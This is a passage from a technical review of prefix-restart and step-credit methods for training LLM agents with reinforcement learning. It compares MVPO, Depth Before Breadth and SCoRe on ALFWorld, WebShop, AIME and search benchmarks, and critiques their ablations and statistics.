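The method begins with a sliding start, which moves back three steps whenever the pass rate from the current point reaches a threshold (60% on ALFWorld and 78% on WebShop). Openings are five steps long at this stage, so they can extend past the previous starting point into a part of the task the agent has already mastered. Once most tasks pass the threshold from their original start, every rollout begins there, and the openings grow by three steps at a time.

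By the end of the sliding stage on WebShop, all eight openings led to the same endpoint in 46% of groups, which makes the left advantage zero. Moving to the full-task start raised the average number of endpoints from 2.2 to 6.7. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the sliding stage alone, with ordinary advantages, reached 68.8% success. Adding the full-task stage gave 74.7%, using paired advantages in the sliding stage gave 76.6%, and using them in both stages gave 80.2%. About half of this 11.4-point improvement came from practice on the whole task, with no new credit rule.

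Du and colleagues state that the method needs successful reference runs and an environment that can resume from intermediate states, and that both advantages vanish if every continuation fails.

### MVPO: credit for good beginnings in failed runs

MVPO gives credit to early steps without restarts. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes*, found that early in WebShop training, over 90% of steps under GRPO and about 65% under GiGPO had an advantage of zero. Some failed runs had begun well. In an ALFWorld task that required putting a cooled mug on a countertop, one failed run had picked up the mug and was approaching the fridge, while the others wandered or took the wrong object.

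MVPO reduces each step to a short description: in ALFWorld, the type of location, up to two visible objects, and roughly how many steps have passed. Steps with the same description form a region, and a run that leaves a region and later returns to it merges the regions in between. Each region $c$ then gets a *potential*. The implementation computes it as

$$\Phi(c)=\bar p(c)+0.2\,\big(r_{\text{progress}}(c)-r_{\text{loop}}(c)\big),$$

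where $\bar p$ is the average progress through a list of milestones from that region onwards, $r_{\text{progress}}$ is the share of visits followed by further progress, and $r_{\text{loop}}$ is the share that belong to a loop. The main text gives a somewhat different formula, which also includes the share of runs through the region that succeeded.

Suppose that runs in which the agent holds the mug have $\bar p=0.5$, with progress after 60% of visits and loops in 10%, so the potential is 0.60. Runs in which it is in the kitchen without the mug have $\bar p=0.3$, with progress after 40% of visits and loops in 40%, so the potential is 0.30. The advantage of an action is $\gamma\Phi(c')-\Phi(c)$, where $c'$ is the next region and $\gamma=0.95$. Before rescaling, picking up the mug has an advantage of $0.95\times0.60-0.30=+0.27$, and putting it back has an advantage of $0.95\times0.30-0.60=-0.32$.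 The agent therefore learns to pick up the mug even when the run fails.

This is the one-step temporal-difference error from PPO, with a hand-built score in place of the critic. As with OPRL, potential-based shaping's guarantee of preserving the optimal policy doesn't apply, because each action gets only its own change in potential. If the score is wrong, the agent learns to raise it even when that doesn't help complete the task.

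MVPO contains that risk in two ways. It uses the potential only at states that several steps share and where every visit led to the same return; elsewhere it keeps GiGPO's comparison, or gives no step-level credit if the state occurred once. It also weakens the potential as the agent improves, multiplying it by

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\bar s-s_0}{1-s_0},$$

where $s_0$ is the initial success rate and $\bar s$ a running average of the current one, subject to a small minimum. On ALFWorld, success rose from about 13% to 82.5% during training, which lowers $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.20. Without this fading, WebShop success was 60.4%, below GiGPO's 65.0%. With it, success was 70.3%.

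The next table gives success rates for both methods with Qwen2.5 models. Both papers list the same GRPO and GiGPO scores, which Du and colleagues took from the GiGPO paper. For GiGPO, each column shows the better of its two variants.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 67.4% | 90.8% | 75.2% |
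| MVPO | 91.1% | 70.3% | 91.9% | 75.5% |
| Depth Before Breadth | 90.1% | 80.2% | 96.1% | 82.6% |

Depth Before Breadth has larger gains on WebShop than the others, but unlike them, it had successful reference runs to learn from. Its margins of error come from three evaluations of a single trained model, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

MVPO mainly speeds up early training. On ALFWorld, the smaller model's success rate after 60 updates was 57.0% with MVPO and 37.5% with GiGPO, but by update 90 the rates were 78.1% and 76.6%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the final differences are about one point or less. These gains are still useful because MVPO adds half a second or less to each update.

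MVPO's main weakness is its descriptions and milestones, which Zhou and Li wrote by hand as rules for matching strings such as "you pick up". They acknowledge that the method works less well when progress is hard to read from the text, which is the case in open-ended search. They report an average of 44.3% on seven search datasets, compared with 42.1% for GiGPO, but the seven scores listed for MVPO average 38.7%. One of those scores, 30.4% compared with GiGPO's 64.1%, may be a misprint. MVPO also cannot credit a good opening that the agent never produces.

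### Mixing starts and checking for transfer

The share of full-task starts ranges from a quarter in PrefixRL to half of the hard problems in POPE and 70% in VSR. Chai and colleagues raised the share while training their phone agent, and Depth Before Breadth also raised it during training. The tasks differ too much for these results to show which share is best, but raising it over time makes sense. At a pass rate of 1%, all the rollouts get the same reward in 92% of full-task groups of eight, so a large share early in training would mostly waste rollouts. A reasonable plan is to begin with about a quarter of runs starting from the full task, raise the share to half once a quarter of the full-task groups contain both successes and failures (a pass rate of about 3.5%), and finish on full tasks alone.

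It helps to count steps as well as groups. If a quarter of the groups run the full task for eight steps and the rest run for four, the full-task groups use 40% of the steps.

Prefixes should be shortened when the agent succeeds from the current starting point 60% to 80% of the time. The pass rate will drop after each cut. If it drops to nearly zero, the cut was too large, and removing only one or two steps is safer. It's also better to keep a range of prefix lengths in the batch than to shorten them all together, which is what R3's staged version did.

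The full-task pass rate on held-out tasks, from the list of things to log, measures transfer. If it stays flat while the restarted pass rate rises, transfer has failed, and two other measurements show why: how often the agent reaches the restart point unaided, and how often it succeeds after doing so. The numbers below are invented for the search question, assuming that the agent can succeed only by way of Gossett.

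| Situation | Reaches Gossett unaided | Then succeeds | Succeeds from a saved prefix | Full-task pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Early steps have not improved | 2% | 95% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Skill works only after saved prefixes | 2% | 50% | 95% | 1% |
| Transfer has worked | 40% | 90% | 95% | 36% |

If the early steps have not improved, the agent needs more full-task rollouts, shorter prefixes, or a method that credits those steps directly. If the agent shows the skill only when it starts from saved prefixes, those prefixes probably differ from the histories it produces itself, and using prefixes from its own recent runs should help.

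On hard tasks, noise can make the full-task curve look flat even when the agent is improving. Distinguishing a 1% success rate from a 2% one takes about 1,800 rollouts from each version of the agent, by the approximation used earlier for testing a step. That is roughly four attempts at each of 450 held-out tasks. With a validation set of 100 rollouts, this doubling would usually go undetected.

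## Testing where a reported gain comes from

SCoRe is a good case for tracing a gain to its causes, because it applies both prefix restarts and key-step rewards to agents with tools, and Lyu and colleagues removed each in turn. Their results make it likely that both help, but don't show why the restarts help, because a restart simultaneously changes the remaining horizon, the pass rate and the situations the agent practises.

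### SCoRe's results

The main student is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the teacher is the 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. The student has a Python interpreter and a Google search tool that returns short snippets, and can take up to eight steps in both training and testing. It first imitates about 4,100 complete teacher runs, then about 10,000 corrected runs of the kind described in the section on finding the error. It then goes through reinforcement learning for three passes over about 10,900 further tasks, using GRPO with groups of 16.

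Lyu and colleagues tested the student on four mathematics benchmarks and four sets of questions that need several searches. The table separates the two AIME competitions from the other six benchmarks, for reasons given below.

| 7B student | All eight | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe before reinforcement learning | 46.1 | 26.7 | 18.7 | 53.9 |
| SCoRe without short rollouts | 48.4 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 56.2 |
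| SCoRe without key-step rewards | 49.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 57.4 |
| Full SCoRe | 52.3 | 38.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 48.2 | 22.6 | 26.0 | 56.2 |
| Imitation, then ARPO | 49.2 | 32.0 | 27.4 | 55.7 |

The untrained teacher averaged 51.1, slightly below its student. SCoRe also beat GRPO by 5.2 points and ARPO by 3.3 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, and by 6.0 and 1.9 points, respectively, with a Llama-3.1-8B student.

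The comparison with GRPO and ARPO tests the whole SCoRe method, including the corrected runs and the teacher's help. It is also a rough comparison, because most of the GRPO and ARPO scores come from the ARPO paper rather than from new training runs on SCoRe's data.

Two further experiments suggest that reinforcement learning adds something beyond the teacher's corrections. Imitating 10,000 corrected runs instead of 5,000 brought no clear gain. DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected steps, improved only marginally on imitation when it used the same corrections as SCoRe's reinforcement learning.

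### What the ablations isolate

The two ablated versions are a better test than the outside baselines because they share SCoRe's data and training pipeline. Removing the short rollouts lowers the average score by 3.9 points, and removing the key-step rewards lowers it by 2.6. The full version has the highest score on all eight benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues call the ablations compute-matched. If anything, the version without short rollouts probably generated more text, since its runs begin at the question, but it still scored lower than the full version.

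The table lacks a version trained on the same data with neither remedy, so we can't tell how much restarts contribute on their own. If plain GRPO from the full task would have left the student at 46.1, restarts alone add 3.6 points, key-step rewards alone add 2.3, and the combined gain is the sum of the two. If it would have reached 48.2, like the outside baseline, restarts alone add 1.5 points, key-step rewards alone add 0.2, and most of the combined gain appears only when both are used.

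The second possibility is plausible because a full-task rollout may never reach the decision that the key-step reward scores. Removing the restarts can therefore also disable much of the reward, so the 3.9 points may include part of the reward's effect.

The ablations also do not show that lower gradient variance caused the gain from restarts, because Lyu and colleagues did not measure that variance. Other possible explanations are more groups with mixed rewards (see the section on variance) and more practice at the decision that went wrong.

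### Longer searches and tasks the teacher could not fix

For longer web searches, the student was Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off. In the step-reward baseline, described in the section on key-step rewards, the teacher grades every step. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with imitation on the hardest questions, and used twice as much training data as SCoRe.

| Method | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam | xBench | WebWalker | Average |
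|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then GRPO | 32.0 | 7.8 | 20.0 | 29.0 | 22.2 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with step rewards | 34.0 | 9.6 | 23.0 | 35.5 | 25.5 |
| Imitation, then ARPO | 38.8 | 8.8 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 25.8 |
| ReLIFT | 35.0 | 9.4 | 23.0 | 39.5 | 26.7 |
| SCoRe before reinforcement learning | 28.2 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 | 25.4 |
| Full SCoRe | 40.8 | 11.0 | 27.0 | 43.0 | 30.5 |

SCoRe beats the step-reward baseline by 5.0 points, but the two students started reinforcement learning at different levels. SCoRe's student averaged 25.4 before reinforcement learning, while ordinary imitation gave 22.8. If the step-reward baseline started at 22.8, reinforcement learning added 2.7 points to its score and 5.1 to SCoRe's. About half of the 5.0-point gap would then have existed before reinforcement learning.

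Most of SCoRe's 5.1-point gain comes from GAIA, where it answered 13 more of the 103 questions correctly. The gain on WebWalker was 1.5 points.

WebWalker also inflates SCoRe's lead over ARPO, which is 12.5 points on that benchmark and about 2 on each of the other three. Lyu and colleagues describe these benchmarks as fully absent from the training data, yet list WebWalker among the sources of their training questions. The test questions may still be new, but the student was trained on questions of this type.

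Lyu and colleagues report gains of 7.0 points in mathematics and 5.9 in search on 200 held-out tasks that the teacher's corrections had failed to rescue. These gains are less certain than they look. The reported starting rate is 0% because of how the tasks were chosen, and the same student would probably have solved some of them by trying again. If about half of the tasks come from each domain and the two sets of results are treated as independent, the standard error of each gain is nearly six points.

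They also read 50 such tasks that became solvable after reinforcement learning, and attributed only 12% to luck in generation, such as a tool call that happened to have the right format. Most of the others showed a better search or an added check. This suggests the student learned something useful, but it doesn't link the improvement to restarts, because they didn't run either ablated version on this test.

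### Thirty problems and one training run

AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have 30 problems each, so one extra correct answer raises the score on either by 3.3 points. These two benchmarks make up a quarter of the eight-benchmark average but account for 54% of the apparent gain from short rollouts and 65% of the gain from key-step rewards. Without them, the average gain from short rollouts falls from 3.9 points to 2.4, and the gain from key-step rewards falls from 2.6 points to 1.2. On the four search benchmarks, the key-step reward adds less than one point.

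Lyu and colleagues averaged the AIME results over five runs in their main comparison. The full version's scores of 38.0% and 28.7% are consistent with this, since they equal 57 and 43 correct answers out of 150. But the ablated versions' scores equal 9, 6, 10 and 6 correct answers out of 30, which is consistent with a single run. If all four scores were five-run averages, the chance that all would be whole numbers out of 30 is about 1 in 600. The ablated versions therefore probably took each AIME test only once.

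When Zhu and colleagues tested the same trained model repeatedly on AIME 2025, its scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 to 5.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the standard deviation was 0.5 to 1.3 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the 8.7-point gap on AIME 2025 between full SCoRe and either ablated version is only about 1.6 standard errors.

More tests of the same model reduce this noise but not the differences between training runs. Two runs with the same settings draw different rollouts, make different early updates and can produce quite different agents. In the VSR paper's repeated BabyAI runs, success rates differed by almost eight points under identical settings. A lucky training run can raise all eight benchmark scores together, so winning on all eight is weaker evidence than winning eight independent experiments. SCoRe reports one result per version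 in its ablations.

### What the teacher knew

SCoRe's teacher can put the true answer into its corrections, as it did in the Deep Purple question. The GRPO baseline uses the answer only to compute the reward, and the imitation baseline uses it only to discard failed teacher runs.

Both ablated versions still depend on the true answer, because the teacher used it to choose the restart point and to write the step that the reward favors. To measure its effect, a trainer could repeat the experiment with a teacher that is told only that the agent's answer was wrong. An easier check is to remove every correction containing a name or number that appears in the true answer but not in the question or any earlier step, then train again.

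The teacher model also graded the mathematics and long-search answers at test time. Full SCoRe scored 26.5% on OlymMath with this grader, but 16.0% in a separate comparison that used exact matching. Exact matching rejects some correct answers written in a different form, so the gap doesn't prove that the grader was too generous. The same model graded every SCoRe version, so a generous grader would distort the ablations less than the absolute scores.

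### A comparison that separates the causes

The easiest useful addition would be the missing version, trained on SCoRe's data with full-task starts and only the final reward. Comparing the other versions with it would show how much restarts and key-step rewards each contribute alone, but not why restarts help. Testing that requires starting points that differ in one respect at a time.

1. Take the student as it was before reinforcement learning and collect several runs of each task.
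2. Cut these runs at different steps, and measure the pass rate from each cut with about 25 continuations.
3. Choose one starting point per task for each row of the table below. Drop a task from every row if one row has no suitable starting point for it.
4. Train each row twice, with and without the key-step reward, and test every trained model from the full task.

In the example, the student has a 10% chance of success starting from the question and a 40% chance starting from SCoRe's restart point, where four steps remain. The last three columns give the expected result if one explanation accounts for the whole gain.

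| Starting point | Steps left | Pass rate | Shorter horizon | Better pass rate | Practice at the failed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full task | 8 | 10% | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| SCoRe's prefix | 4 | 40% | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Random prefix | 1 to 7 | Varies | Gain | Some gain | Little gain |
| Same pass rate, more steps left | 7 | 40% | Little gain | Gain | Little gain |
| Same length, lower pass rate | 4 | 10% | Gain | Little gain | Little gain |
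| Same length and pass rate, another decision | 4 | 40% | Gain | Gain | Little gain |

The search question has suitable prefixes. A run whose first search happens to return Gossett's name provides a prefix with seven steps left and roughly the usual pass rate. A run that spent four steps on the wrong actor provides a prefix with four steps left and a low pass rate.

Every row needs a decision for the key-step reward to score, so the teacher should write a good next step for every prefix, even where the student made no mistake. For full-task starts, the judge must look for the relevant decision anywhere in the run. If the key-step reward helps mainly by giving a signal to groups with no success, it should help most in the rows with a 10% pass rate. If it helps because the teacher's steps contain information that the student lacks, it should help at every pass rate. If restarts matter only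 because they get the agent to the rewarded decision, they should produce no gain without the key-step reward.

For a fair comparison, the eight-step limit should include the prefix, or restarted agents would get extra steps. Pass rates also change during training, so prefixes that matched at first may not match later. The trainer can track this using the results it already has from the training groups.

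A more direct test of the variance explanation is to reduce the noise of full-task training by using more rollouts per update, until its signal-to-noise ratio matches that of the restarted version. If lower noise caused the gain, the two versions should then learn equally fast per update. If the restarted version still learns faster, something else is helping it.

The complete design has six kinds of starting point and two reward rules, so three training runs of each combination make 36 runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 2.4 points, as it was for full VSR, the standard error is 0.8 points for the effect of the reward and 1.4 points for the difference between two kinds of starting point. Effects as large as those in SCoRe's ablations would be about three standard errors. But a single run on SCoRe's full data takes about 520,000 rollouts, so a smaller set of tasks would be more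 practical.

### Partial separations in existing work

*PivotRL* comes closest to separating the effect of pass rate from that of length. All its rollouts last one step, so a shorter horizon cannot explain the gain from filtering its starting points. The gain most likely comes from mixed rewards, although the filter also changes which decisions the agent practises.

Prefix Sampling separates a balanced start from an easy one, because adding failed prefixes, which make the task harder, sped up training further.

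Zhu and colleagues also found that more mixed groups don't always mean faster learning. Always cutting runs halfway gave 85.1 mixed groups per update and adjusting the cut gave 80.2, yet the adjusted version peaked sooner. It may have peaked sooner because it kept average pass rates closer to 50%, but each version was trained only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

### A checklist for reading a paper on restarts

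1. **Count the cost of the prefixes.** This includes failed attempts, teacher calls, expert runs and any continuations used to check or filter starting points. Setlur and colleagues count theirs, while *PivotRL* leaves out its filtering.
2. **Ask what the comparison holds equal.** At equal numbers of updates, restarted rollouts usually generate fewer tokens, which makes the method look less efficient than it is. Updates can also take longer. In the 8-billion-parameter mathematics run by Zhu and colleagues, Prefix Sampling reached the baseline's best score in 27% fewer updates but only 19% less time. GPU-hours capture both effects: their 14-billion-parameter coding run needed 2,122 instead of 4,259.
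3. **Look for repeated training.** Several tests of one trained model don't count. Three training runs per version are a minimum, and small gains need more.
4. **Check where the tests start.** The main result should come from new tasks with no prefix, not from a training curve that includes restarted rollouts.
5. **Compare best scores with best scores.** If the new method peaks early, a comparison at that update makes a slower baseline look worse than it eventually becomes.
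6. **List what else changed.** A restart often comes with new data, a stronger teacher or a different starting model. A good ablation changes only one of these.

All five methods in the table report tests from the full task.

| Method | Cost of obtaining prefixes | What the main comparison holds equal | Repeated training | What the controls separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Shared by the ablations, absent from the GRPO baseline | Data and training pipeline, in the ablations | None reported | Each remedy's effect when the other is present |
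| VSR | Almost none for agents; DeepSeek-R1 solutions not counted in mathematics | Updates, with token totals for agents | Three runs each for one ablation | Replay from scoring, roughly |
| Prefix Sampling | Included in running time | Data and rollouts per task, with times reported | None reported | Balanced starts from easy ones |
| PivotRL | Expert runs and filtering not counted | Data against supervised training; score reached against full reinforcement learning | None reported | Mixed rewards from length |
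| PrefixRL | Included | Total compute | None reported | Prefixes as starting points from prefixes as text to imitate |
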